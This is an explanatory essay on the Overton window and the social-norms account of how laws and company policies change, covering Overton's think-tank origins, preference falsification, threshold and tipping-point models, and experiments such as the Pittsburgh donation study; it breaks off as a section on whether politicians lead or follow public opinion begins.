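# The Overton Window and the Social-Norms Account of How Laws and Company Policies Change

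## What does the social-norms account say, and where did the Overton window come from?

The social-norms account holds that governments and companies adopt lasting policies only after the range of publicly acceptable opinion has moved, so people who want a new policy should work on the public first and on officials second. Its best-known form is the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without seeming too extreme to hold office. Joseph Overton, an executive at an American think tank, devised the idea in the 1990s to explain his employer's work to donors. Many kinds of campaigners have since taken it up, including people who work on AI safety, some of whom use it to decide how bluntly to talk about the dangers of advanced AI.

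The social-norms account consists of several causal claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. Separating them requires a few definitions and some history.

### Norms, opinions and salience

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and think it ought to be followed. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential version of this definition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the wish to conform depends on both beliefs. If people lose those beliefs, they may stop following the norm even though their personal tastes haven't changed. Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) uses this condition to distinguish social norms from moral ones. Someone can passably excuse not paying club dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier who kills prisoners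 can't excuse it by saying that his comrades did the same.

The encyclopedia also describes a 1972 survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. Their private opinion was much more tolerant than their perceived opinion (what they thought other landlords thought). Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think.

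Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A landlord can be willing to house an unmarried couple but hardly care about the question, because he worries more about whether the rent will arrive. A yes-or-no survey cannot measure how much he cares.

Any of these can change without the others. The landlord might learn at a trade meeting that his competitors are as relaxed as he is, which changes only his perceived opinion. A local scandal might make the subject urgent without changing anyone's position. So a campaigner's report that "opinion has moved" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind. Perceived opinion seems to matter a good deal for predicting what people do. Bicchieri reports that many studies fail to find a link between people's personal beliefs about right conduct and their behaviour, and that behaviour is more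 reliably linked to what people think their group approves of. If that is right, a theory of political change has a reason to consider norms as well as ordinary polls.

### The window of political possibilities

The Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan, opened in 1987, when Overton was working at Dow Chemical. He first volunteered on its fundraising, then joined the staff in 1992. Prospective donors kept asking him why they should give money to a think tank, which could not pass laws, instead of a politician, who could.

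Overton replied that politicians cannot pass whatever they like either. According to the Mackinac Center, they can enact only what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". A candidate funded by a donor has to work within the range of popular policies, while a think tank can try to change that range. Overton called it the "window of political possibilities" and made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window. His colleague Joseph Lehman recalled on a Mackinac Center podcast that the brochure was too difficult and too expensive to produce. Because the theory began as a fundraising pitch, the people who first told its success stories had a motive to credit think tanks, though that does not make the theory wrong.

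The cardboard slider ran along a scale on which Overton ordered all the conceivable policies on one topic by how much government they involved. He drew the scale vertically so that nobody would confuse it with left and right, and put the most government at the bottom ("less free") and the least at the top ("more free"). In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman uses income tax as the simple case, with a rate of 100 per cent at one end, zero at the other, and every other rate in between. At any moment, some range of neighbouring policies is politically safe. That range can move up or down the scale, and can widen or narrow.

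*The Overton Window* (Lehman, 2010) treats a policy as safe, or inside the window, when officeholders believe they can support it and survive the next election. The window therefore depends on how officeholders perceive public opinion. Politicians who misread their voters will act as if the window were narrower or wider than the range of policies those voters would tolerate.

The reasoning behind this comes from public choice economics, which treats politicians as self-interested, like everyone else. Russell (2006), the earliest published essay on the window for general readers, explains that legislators want to be re-elected and voters punish those who stray too far, so most legislators stay inside the range whatever they privately think best. Lehman (2009) adds that social change comes first, then political change, then policy change. Some politicians shift the window themselves, but Lehman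 treats them as rare.

Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, aged 43, without having written the idea down. Lehman, who had joined him at the centre in 1995 and later became its president, built a presentation around the idea. He and his colleagues renamed it the Overton window and taught it to visiting staff from other think tanks.

### School choice, step by step

In April 2006 Joshua Treviño, a conservative blogger who worked at a free-market think tank, published a post that gave the idea its best-known ladder. The progressive site Daily Kos reprinted much of it the following month. An idea on its way to becoming law, Treviño wrote, passes roughly through these steps:

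1. Unthinkable
2. Radical
3. Acceptable
4. Sensible
5. Popular
6. Policy

This ladder differs from Overton's scale, though people often merge the two. Overton ranked policies by how much government they involve, and a policy's place in that order never changes. Treviño ranked ideas by how the public receives them, so a policy can move up or down the ladder as the window shifts.

Overton's favourite illustration was school choice in Michigan. For decades the state assigned children to a public school by their address. The Mackinac Center recalls that the only question policymakers discussed about public education was how much more money to give it. Private schools already existed, and a politician in the 1980s could propose small changes for home schooling, but not charter schools, which are publicly funded and run independently. On Treviño's ladder, charter schools were unthinkable, or at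 best radical.

The centre argued in public for giving parents more options, and Michigan residents heard about such options working elsewhere. In time, Russell writes, a candidate could back home schooling or even charter schools and still win elections, which puts those ideas at the "acceptable" or "sensible" stage. By 2006 charter schools were well established. According to a Mackinac Center timeline, the legislature voted in 2011 to phase out the cap on charter schools. A Mackinac Center study found that nearly 100,000 pupils took part in 2011–12 in a separate programme that lets children attend public schools outside their home district. The bottom edge of the window rose too, meaning that it became unwise for a politician to propose new restrictions on home schooling.

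Different parts of the programme gained acceptance at different speeds. In 2006 Treviño rated home schooling as popular, tax credits for tuition as sensible, and vouchers (public money that parents can spend on private schools) as only acceptable. Michigan had recently rejected vouchers by a wide margin. Treviño did not see this as a problem for the theory. He told the Daily Kos writer by email that the method creates political possibilities, and that winning elections and passing bills is separate work.

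The story is weak evidence. It covers one state, the winning side tells it, and nobody compares Michigan with a similar state that had no such think tank. One detail in Russell's version is also hard to reconcile with Lehman's order of events. If Michigan voters grew more supportive of school choice because they saw it succeed elsewhere, then policy in those places came first and helped change opinion in Michigan.

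### Persuading people, or looking moderate by comparison

Two different theories now go by Overton's name. In the persuasion version, which is the Mackinac Center's view, the window moves when people are convinced that an unpopular idea is good. Lehman writes in The Daily Wire that shifting the window always involves persuading people to prefer a new policy or at least accept it. Somebody has to come to believe something, but the belief can be false and the persuasion dishonest. The Mackinac Center concedes in its online explanation of the window that lies and mistakes can move it, and gives the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example.

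In the contrast version, voicing an extreme idea makes a milder one look reasonable, even if the extreme idea convinces no one. Suppose a campaigner wants school vouchers. Under the persuasion version, she argues for vouchers until enough voters like them. Under the contrast version, she demands the closure of every public school so that vouchers look like a compromise. Polls could help distinguish the two, because persuasion should raise support for the policy she argues for, while under contrast, support for closing the schools can stay near zero as long as support for vouchers rises.

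The contrast version appeared almost as soon as the idea spread beyond think tanks. The Daily Kos writer who reprinted Treviño's ladder in May 2006 wrote that Republicans brought radical proposals into public debate so that older radical proposals would seem moderate beside them. That claim does not appear in the passages he quoted from Treviño, but Treviño replied that the writer had got it "pretty much right", so outsiders were not solely responsible for the confusion. A month later, another Daily Kos writer applied the theory to the conservative commentator Ann Coulter, arguing that her job was to say outrageous things so that the party's actual plans would sound mild.

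Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, brought the Overton window to a mass audience. The villain of his 2010 thriller *The Overton Window* is a public-relations man, and one character explains that the plotters put "a false extreme at both ends" of a debate to make the middle look moderate. The novel sold 329,000 copies in six months. Laura Marsh, writing in The New Republic in 2016, argues that its success established the popular view of the window as a conspiratorial trick.

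The American presidential campaign of 2015 and 2016 then made the term common. Donald Trump proposed a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims entering the country, and many liberal commentators used the window to explain how the debate had shifted. Others applied it to Bernie Sanders, the British Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn and Britain's vote to leave the European Union. In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, Matthew Yglesias calls the contrast version a mutant and quotes the television host Rachel Maddow, who told viewers in December 2015 that the theory was about advocating "super-extreme positions" so that slightly milder ones would start to look plausible. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* reports that David French of *National Review* thought this description too mild for Trump, who he said had "smashed" the window.

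Lehman complains, in a remark that Slow Boring reproduces, that pundits treat the window as a tool for manipulation, which he says is like thinking that gravity exists for dropping pianos on people's heads. In his view, the window describes a limit on politicians and doesn't recommend a trick. He is right about what Overton meant. But his own centre states that it uses the window to help promote its policies, so the window has been a tool from the beginning, and the disagreement is over what kind of tool it is. His objection also doesn't settle whether contrast works, because even if Overton meant persuasion, the people who misread him could have found a real effect by accident.

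### Four links in the chain

Put Overton's idea together with the research on norms and the full social-norms account comes out as four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Advocates change what people can say in public without paying for it.
2. People who hear the new talk revise their beliefs about what others accept.
3. Politicians and companies adjust their policies to fit.
4. The resulting policies last.

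Overton had only legislators in mind. Companies face no elections, so anyone who extends the account to them has to name some other penalty, such as losing customers, staff or investors.

The claim that advocates move the Overton window would be weaker if events regularly opened subjects to discussion whether or not anyone had campaigned on them. Lehman himself gives an example. Within weeks of the arrival of COVID-19, governments closed businesses, banned travel and required masks, and most people went along with measures they would not have tolerated a month earlier. By his account, advocates on both sides got to work afterwards. Long campaigns that make a subject no easier to raise would also count against the claim, and there are probably many of these, since failed campaigns attract few historians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to expect them: nobody can deliberately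 change a norm as simply as a legislature can amend a law.

Testing whether people revise their beliefs about each other requires surveying them about both their own views and what they think everyone else believes. If public talk changes but guesses about other people do not, the account fails at that step. If the guesses change only after private views have changed, ordinary persuasion explains the change and the theory of norms adds little. The evidence favours the account most when private views barely change and people discover that others already shared them. This can happen when many people have been hiding what they think (preference falsification) and one admission prompts the next.

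The claim that politicians adjust to public opinion would fail if laws changed before public opinion did, or stayed the same long after it had changed. The Mackinac Center (2025) presents the tightening of American drunk-driving laws as a case in which public opinion changed first, though the laws may also have changed public opinion. In 2010 Lehman judged President Obama's health care law to be outside the window, and proposed as a test that the coming elections would show whether its supporters suffered "Overton's Revenge". Democrats lost the House of Representatives that November, but the law they had passed survived the attempt to repeal it in 2017. Lehman was right that the vote was risky, but the case fits poorly with the view that a policy must be inside the window before it can become lasting law.

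Laws that fall while the public still supports them, or survive without that support, would count against the account's claim about which policies last. Lehman contrasts Prohibition, whose social movement "did not prove strong enough" to sustain it, with certain environmental laws, which he says lasted because strong movements supported them. This reasoning is circular, because his only evidence that the Prohibition movement was weak is that the policy failed. Michigan's right-to-work law, which stopped employers from requiring workers to support a union, is harder for him to explain. Lehman counts it among the centre's great successes, an idea that went from unthinkable to something the people wanted, but a Democratic legislature and governor repealed it in 2023. Lehman replies that polls still show the public opposes compulsory support for unions. If he is right, the law was repealed even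 though the window had not moved.

The Mackinac Center uses the same circular reasoning in its online explanation, where it infers that Prohibition was inside the window from the fact that it became law. By that method, any law that passes must have been inside the window, so no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test has to locate the window before looking at what the legislature did, using polls, surveys of perceived opinion or what happens to candidates who take a position. Lehman calls the position of the window's edges "a judgment call" and admits that the concept makes what might otherwise seem a guess look slightly more precise.

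### One country, two windows

Marsh's main objection in The New Republic is that a single national window may no longer exist. She argues that by 2016 the Republican base accepted one set of policies and Democrats another, and that talk of "the" window expressed nostalgia for a centre that had gone. French, writing from the right, came to a similar view. "We've got two windows now," he wrote, one for red America and one for blue. The John Locke Foundation quoted his column in *radicals impact on the left and right* (2018).

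Marsh's second objection is that the theory focuses attention on a handful of activists and away from the voters whose opinions are supposed to have changed. She writes that Trump did not need to move a consensus to the right, because a bloc of voters already found his proposals desirable. This challenges the claim that advocates move the window, and it applies whether a country has one window or several.

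The complaint about polarisation is easier to answer, because Overton's reasoning never required one window per country. Lehman ties the window to a lawmaker's own constituents, and the Mackinac Center opens its explanation with a policy that can win an election in one country while no politician in another will support it. Norms also hold within a reference group, the people whose conduct and approval matter to the person deciding what to do. Bicchieri imagines a motorcycle club whose members must all wear a red bandanna on the Sunday ride. Leaving it at home would offend the other riders and nobody else in town. Similarly, the window for a legislator in a safe seat depends mostly on the voters in his own party's primary, and a company's window depends on the customers and employees it cannot do without.

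*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a simulation of online debate, shows one way to formalize this. The model represents attitudes as numbers on a line centered on zero. A "hard" window of width $w_H$ is the same for everybody, and anyone who expresses an attitude $a$ with $|a| > w_H/2$ incurs a penalty $c_H$. A "soft" window differs from person to person. Its edges are the highest and lowest attitudes on the topic that the person remembers others expressing, $a^{\max}$ and $a^{\min}$, and speaking outside them carries a penalty $c_S$. Two people who listen to different crowds will therefore have different soft windows, and a country split into two camps will have two clusters of them.

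Under the soft rule, a single remembered remark beyond the old edge is enough to widen the listener's window, even if the listener thought the remark was absurd. This is closer to permission than to persuasion or contrast, because going this far no longer carries a penalty once someone else has gone further. The modellers assumed this rule, and experiments would need to test whether real people behave this way.

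If different groups have different windows, "the window has shifted" means little unless the speaker says whose window. Separate windows also allow a sharper prediction about which laws last. To pass a law, a legislature needs a policy that lies inside the windows of enough members. If the policy lies inside both parties' windows, the law can survive a change of government. If it lies only inside the majority's window, the next majority repeals it, which is roughly what happened to right-to-work in Michigan. A campaign could therefore move one party's window a long way without making its law any safer.

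## How can an unsayable opinion become ordinary within a few years?

An opinion can become ordinary quickly if many people already hold it but have been keeping quiet. Each person who speaks up makes it slightly safer for the next, so public talk can change within months even if hardly anyone changes their mind. Social scientists worked out this mechanism in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to explain riots and revolutions. Under the social-norms account, it is a reason to expect sudden shifts and to doubt that anyone can plan when they happen.

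### Keeping quiet

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some great revolutions surprise nearly everyone yet look inevitable in hindsight. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini publicly promised that the monarchy would soon collapse but told close associates that the Shah would survive. After the Shah fell, writers readily listed the causes, from corruption to the brutality of the secret police.

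Kuran's answer is preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. In his model, people choose which side to support publicly by weighing their reputation against their integrity. Supporting the larger side brings more rewards and fewer punishments, but the further its view is from their own, the more unpleasant it is to pretend to hold it. People ignore how their choice affects who governs, because one person's support is too small to matter.

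Put the government's position at 0 and the opposition's at 1, and let $x$ be where a person privately stands between them. Let $S$ be the share of the public, weighted by influence, that this person expects to side with the opposition. The payoffs are

$$V(\text{government}) = f(1-S) + N(1-x), \qquad V(\text{opposition}) = g(S) + N(x)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the reputational rewards from each camp, $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest, and all three functions rise. Suppose for simplicity that all three are the same straight line. The two payoffs are then equal when $x = 1 - S$. Someone at 0.7 leans clearly towards the opposition, but will back the government in public until 30 per cent of the others have come out against it. If only 10 per cent have done so, nobody below 0.9 will join them, and the government looks safe even if most of its subjects want it gone.

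A small event that raises $S$ a little can bring out a few more opponents, which raises $S$ again. Kuran's model also explains why the Shah's strongest private supporters stayed on his side longest, some at great risk after he was deposed. They had the most to lose by pretending to oppose him.

Democracies don't usually imprison people for unpopular opinions, but friends, employers and voters can still punish them, so the same reasoning applies with smaller penalties. But it depends on many people hiding their real opinions. If most people at 0.7 on Kuran's scale were at 0.2 instead, the same small event would bring out hardly anybody.

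### A hundred people in a square

The 30 per cent in that example is a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before a given person will act too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, nobody joins the first person, and the riot ends with one rioter.

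The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, too small a change for an opinion poll to detect. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case, and in the second a deranged troublemaker acting while solid citizens watched.

The general rule is short. Let $r(t)$ be the share of people who have joined by time $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Then

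$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$. In the first crowd, $F$ stays one person ahead of $r$ until everyone has joined. In the second, the two meet after a single rioter.

The same rule applies to saying something unpopular. Two countries or professions could have almost identical private opinions about a policy, yet everybody might discuss it openly in one while only a single person speaks up in the other. An observer might mistakenly attribute this to a deep cultural difference or a brilliant campaign.

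Granovetter's conclusion fits poorly with any account based on norms. He objected to inferring, when a crowd acts together, that its members have come to share a belief about what is right. In his model they don't need to. Some of the 100 are enthusiasts, and others join only because the risk of arrest has fallen. If an opinion spreads this way, how often people voice it in public is poor evidence of whether they once rejected it or have since been convinced.

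The knife-edge result depends on people being perfectly consistent. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the model with people who occasionally act too early or fail to act when their threshold has been met, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. They drew crowds of 100 whose thresholds clustered around 25, with the amount of variation Granovetter had found to be critical. Without errors, only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. With errors, all of them did, usually within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and kept the cascade going. Crowds of 1,000 took ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Occasional errors could also start a cascade in a group where nobody would otherwise have acted first.

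So the missing person with threshold 1 matters most in small groups, such as a party caucus or a company's board. In a large public, the average willingness to act matters more than its exact distribution. But everyone in the simulation can see the whole crowd, while real people mostly see those around them. Granovetter, quoted by Macy and Evtushenko, warned that when an outcome is finely balanced, who is connected to whom may matter more than what individuals want.

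### Opinions released and opinions made

In *Unleashed* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses these ideas to explain how norms for or against discrimination rise and fall. When a norm weakens, people who had been hiding their views feel free to state them. A norm entrepreneur, someone who campaigns for a new norm, can set this off by speaking first or by persuading people that many others secretly agree. An election result or a court ruling can also set it off if people take it as evidence of what others think. If each person who adopts the new norm makes others more likely to adopt it, the result is a norm cascade.

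Sunstein adds that a weakened norm can create new preferences. Suppose someone in an office tells degrading jokes. One coworker has always hated them but laughs along to avoid trouble, and another has never minded them. After the norm changes, both object, and an observer would see the same conduct from each. The new norm has freed the first coworker to express an old opinion, while the second has either formed a new one or is now pretending to mind.

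How fast and how far a campaign can spread an opinion depends on how many people already hold it privately. Those people need only evidence that others agree, and they may start voicing the opinion overnight. Persuading everyone else, or getting them used to the idea, can take longer, and the cascade may stop once the people who already agreed have spoken up.

Hidden preferences make large movements possible and, as Sunstein says, extremely difficult to predict. A forecaster would need to know what people privately think, how many others must speak up before each of them will, and who will notice whom at the critical moment. Anonymous surveys can help reveal private opinions, but people may not know their own thresholds, and no survey can record encounters that haven't happened yet.

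Because of this unpredictability, advocates whose campaign has nothing to show after ten years can always say that support is building privately, and public behavior can't rule this out. Researchers can test the claim by measuring private and public opinion separately. If a norm has let people express views they had hidden, their public statements should change while their anonymous answers stay the same. If it has created new views, the anonymous answers should change too.

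### What news of an election did in Pittsburgh

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) ran almost exactly this test in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. They told half of them that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county in which the city lies. Both statements were true, but they gave participants different impressions of their neighbours.

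The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to cut both legal and illegal immigration. They made the group's position clear to participants by quoting its founder's view that European-American culture needs "a European-American majority, and a clear one at that". Participants paid nothing towards the donation, and they gave up the dollar if they refused.

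Half the participants had a promise of anonymity. The others learned that their individual decisions would go on a website for participants from the area, with hints that their names might appear too. (The researchers never published any names.) The share who authorised the donation was as follows:

| What participants learned | Private decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
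| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news of Trump's win raised the public donation rate by 13 percentage points but did not change the private rate. Participants who had read the news were no longer less likely to donate when others could see their choice. They also gave a higher average estimate of the share of local voters who agreed with the founder's statement, 50.1 per cent against 42.6 per cent. These results match the theory of released opinions, which predicts that a change in perceived opinion will change public behaviour but not private behaviour.

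The comparison leaves open whether news of Trump's win removed a stigma or news of Clinton's win created one. An earlier online experiment by the same researchers suggests that Trump's win removed one. In the weeks before the 2016 election, participants were less willing to donate when a surveyor would know about it. In the week after Trump's victory, that reluctance disappeared. The researchers also considered whether Trump's popularity had simply made it more acceptable to take the money. In a further experiment, they left Trump out, varied what people believed about how popular anti-Muslim views were locally, and found a similar pattern.

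The effect is large for one line of text, though at least two thirds of participants turned down the dollar in every condition. The experiment measured a single decision, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that private views might change later too, because people who hear an opinion more often may come to share it.

A second experiment examined the people who do the judging. The researchers gave each of 1,830 Democrats two dollars to divide with a real donor from the Pittsburgh study. They told each participant that the donor had supported the anti-immigration group, whether that decision had been private or public, and whether Trump or Clinton had won the donor's area. They did not name the area or mention that the donor had received a dollar.

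The Democrats gave an average of 88 cents to people who had donated publicly in a Trump area, and between 78 and 81 cents to the rest. These averages are close, and the difference between public donors in Trump and Clinton areas was borderline statistically significant. The share of Democrats who gave nothing differed much more, at 8 per cent for public donors in Trump areas and 18 to 22 per cent for the others.

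Living among Trump voters excused a public donation but not a private one. Bursztyn and colleagues reason that this is because observers treat conduct as evidence of character. Someone who donates in private must mean it, but someone who donates in front of Trump-voting neighbours may only be trying to fit in, so the donation is weaker evidence of what they believe. On this reading, the Democrats had become less sure that a public donor was hostile to immigrants, rather than more tolerant of such hostility.

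That detail changes how the first link of the social-norms account might work. In this experiment, opponents were less harsh when they thought the view was common enough that people might be expressing it out of conformity. An unpopular view could therefore become safer to express even if its critics dislike it as much as ever.

### Misjudging the neighbours

People start voicing hidden opinions in a cascade only if they had misjudged what others thought, and people often do misjudge this. According to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Politicians also misjudge what voters think.

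Climate policy is the best-known recent example. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans and found that 66 to 80 per cent supported major measures against climate change, depending on the policy. Participants guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent of Americans did. Between 80 and 90 per cent of participants underestimated support, so nearly all supporters of these policies thought they were in the minority when they were in a large majority.

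People outside the United States make the same mistake. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but people around the world underestimated their fellow citizens' willingness.

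This kind of pluralistic ignorance can exist without anyone lying about their views. People may not talk about the subject, and then judge public opinion by whoever is loudest. The surveys may also overstate the hidden majority, since agreeing with a climate policy may be the respectable answer. Researchers can check this with a list experiment, in which participants report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used this method in Germany and the United States and reached the conclusion in its title. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly mention that American college graduates understated their support for immigration restrictions when asked directly.

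Supporting a policy in a survey also takes little effort. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment across 63 countries, support for climate policies averaged 72.2 per cent, but willingness to share climate information on social media averaged 56.9 per cent and ranged from 17.6 per cent in Latvia to 93.3 per cent in Kenya. Some of the people who wouldn't share may have feared disapproval, while others probably didn't care enough to bother, and we can't tell which from their silence alone. Telling the second group that their neighbours agree wouldn't make them care more.

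If misperception keeps people quiet, correcting it should change what they do. The Pittsburgh experiment is fairly good evidence that it can. The researchers estimate that each percentage point added to the perceived popularity of anti-immigrant views raised public donations by 2.3 points, although they asked about perceptions only after the donation, when people might have been justifying themselves. They also cite an experiment in Saudi Arabia in which changing people's beliefs about the norm on women working outside the home changed their behaviour. In a separate American experiment by Andre and colleagues, learning how many others were trying to fight global warming, or thought that people should, led participants to give more to a climate charity.

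Simple messages sent across many cultures have done less. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports the effect of a message about pluralistic ignorance on belief in climate change. In countries with loose norms, where people tolerate more deviation, belief was 2.3 points higher among people who saw the message than among those who didn't. In countries with strict norms, the message didn't raise belief at all, but the difference between the two kinds of country was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Belief was already high almost everywhere, which left little room for it to rise. Belief is also the wrong thing to measure if the theory of released opinion is right, because the theory predicts that people will speak and act differently while their beliefs stay much the same.

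The participants in Pittsburgh faced an immediate choice and thought that specific people nearby might see what they chose. A typical climate message involves neither. Correcting a misperception probably has the most effect in settings like Pittsburgh, where someone already wants to act and is holding back only because of the neighbours.

### Can a committed quarter overturn a norm?

A minority that refuses to follow an existing convention might also cause a sudden change, even if nobody else secretly agreed with them at the start. Earlier estimates of how large the minority must be ranged from 10 per cent of a group, in some theoretical simulations, to 40 per cent, in studies of women in leadership.

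Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, studied this question with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they differed. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and didn't know how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

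The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, no matter the consequences. They made up between roughly 15 and 35 per cent of each group. In the five groups where they made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where they made up 25 per cent or more, a majority adopted the new name. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, uptake was between 72 and 100 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

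The number comes from a simple model of how people learn. Each player remembers the last $M$ encounters and chooses the name most likely to match the next partner's, which is in effect the one that came up most often. The confederates don't need to be a majority, because encounters are random and some players will meet several confederates in a short time. With a memory of 12 encounters, the chance that at least seven partners used the new name is about 1.4 per cent if a quarter of all partners use it, but only about 0.07 per cent if 15 per cent do. A player who has had such a run switches, which makes the new name slightly more common for everybody else. Above the critical size, players switch to the new name this way faster than they switch back.

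The critical size therefore depends on how many encounters people remember. A smaller minority is enough if they remember fewer than five, but if they remember more than 100, lucky runs become rare and the minority must be larger, though still well under half. The size of the population hardly matters. Centola and colleagues found that their model best fitted the players when it assumed memories of 9 to 13 encounters, correctly predicting 80 per cent of choices. With memories of that length, the model's tipping point for large populations is 24.3 per cent. The researchers say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

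Campaigners who quote the figure tend to leave out that warning, and applying the figure to politics has a bigger problem. The players in the experiment had no reason to prefer the old name for the face except that others used it, and they lost nothing by switching once their partners had switched. Coal miners, by contrast, would lose from a proposal to close the mines even if everyone else agreed to it, and they can organise a committed minority of their own, which no group in the experiment had to face. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to established behaviour adds resistance. When they gave the simulated players a bias towards the old convention, the critical size rose only marginally. But enough encounters can still win over a biased player, while some opponents of a real policy will never change their minds.

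The confederates were also "committed" in a demanding sense, since they used the new name in every round and accepted the losses. A poll in which a quarter of the public agrees with a proposal doesn't show how many would keep defending it if it hurt them. For most proposals, that group is likely to be far below a quarter of the public.

The result fits better where a norm is a matter of coordination, such as what people call something or whether a subject is normal to raise at work. These conventions govern which opinions people can voice. A determined minority might therefore make a subject discussable within a profession without changing how its members would vote. Governments can use the same method. Centola and colleagues point to research on people the Chinese government pays to post on social media to steer conversations away from grievances.

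### A window made of penalties

Unlike these models, the 2026 simulation *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* explicitly includes an Overton window, in the form of "hard" and "soft" windows with penalties at their edges. The hard window represents a platform's rules, such as those for deleting extreme posts or labelling misleading ones, and the soft window represents other users' disapproval.

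The simulation follows 100 agents who post in discussion threads on two topics for the equivalent of several decades. Each agent remembers the last 50 opinions it has met and the last 25 it has expressed. It counts as its in-group those whose remembered opinions are closer than average to its own. Before posting, it considers a random change to its current attitude $a$ and compares the two options by their utility:

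$$U(a) = (1-\lambda_{\text{self}})\left[(1-\lambda_{\text{pull}})\,d_{\text{out}} - \lambda_{\text{pull}}\,d_{\text{in}}\right] - \lambda_{\text{self}}\,d_{\text{self}}$$

Here $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ are the average distances from the out-group and the in-group, and $d_{\text{self}}$ is the distance from what the agent has said before. The weights $\lambda_{\text{self}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{pull}}$ set how much the agent values consistency and fitting in with its own side. If the attitude lies outside a window, the agent subtracts the penalty. When the agent expresses a changed attitude, its own attitude moves a fifth of the way in the same direction. In this model, therefore, what agents say changes what they believe, whereas in Kuran's account people have fixed private preferences that they only hide or reveal.

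The modellers looked for conditions in which the population splits into camps and a noticeable share of attitudes in use ends up well outside the hard window. They call this runaway polarization, and they tested four ways a platform could prevent it. Setting the window to the width most favourable to consensus did little to prevent it. Where this meant widening the window, it prevented runaway polarization in 23 per cent of cases. Where it meant narrowing the window, runaway polarization became 83 per cent more common.

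The backfire happens because agents can easily drift out of a very narrow window by chance. The penalty is also flat, so an agent already outside is penalized no more for going further. Raising the penalty a hundredfold, dividing attention evenly between the two topics, and adding influential moderates who pull everyone towards the centre all worked much better. Each prevented runaway polarization in at least 80 per cent of cases. Once polarization had set in, dividing attention evenly no longer helped. The higher penalty reversed it in 52 per cent of cases, and adding moderates reversed it in every case.

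Even when a reversal succeeded, agents kept extreme attitudes that they no longer expressed. Each agent has two identities, each with its own attitudes, much as one person might speak as a parent in one conversation and as a feminist in another. Under pressure, agents stopped expressing the identity that had become extreme and spoke through the milder one. The later the intervention came, the more unspoken extreme attitudes remained. In Kuran's terms, the higher penalty had built up a stock of hidden opinion of the kind that a later shock could release.

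These results come from simulated agents, and the modellers present them as hypotheses for others to test. The moderates' success depends on the assumption that every agent sees them as part of its own in-group, and the modellers concede that polarization may destroy such people's credibility or leave no such people at all. Opinions in the simulation also have no connection to facts. An agent that warns of a flood gains no followers when the flood arrives, so the model cannot represent shifts in the window that happen because events proved someone right.

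## Do politicians follow the public, or lead it?

Lehman insists that politicians follow the public. *The Overton window explained*, in The Week, quotes him as saying that they are "in the business of detecting where the window is", and he says they then move to fit it. In The Daily Wire he adds that lawmakers ratify what the people have already chosen, and that their "peculiar skill" is judging where the window's edges lie, since they got into office by working out what voters would accept. This is the strongest form of the third link in the social-norms account. It implies that policy changes after opinion does, and that politicians read opinion fairly well.

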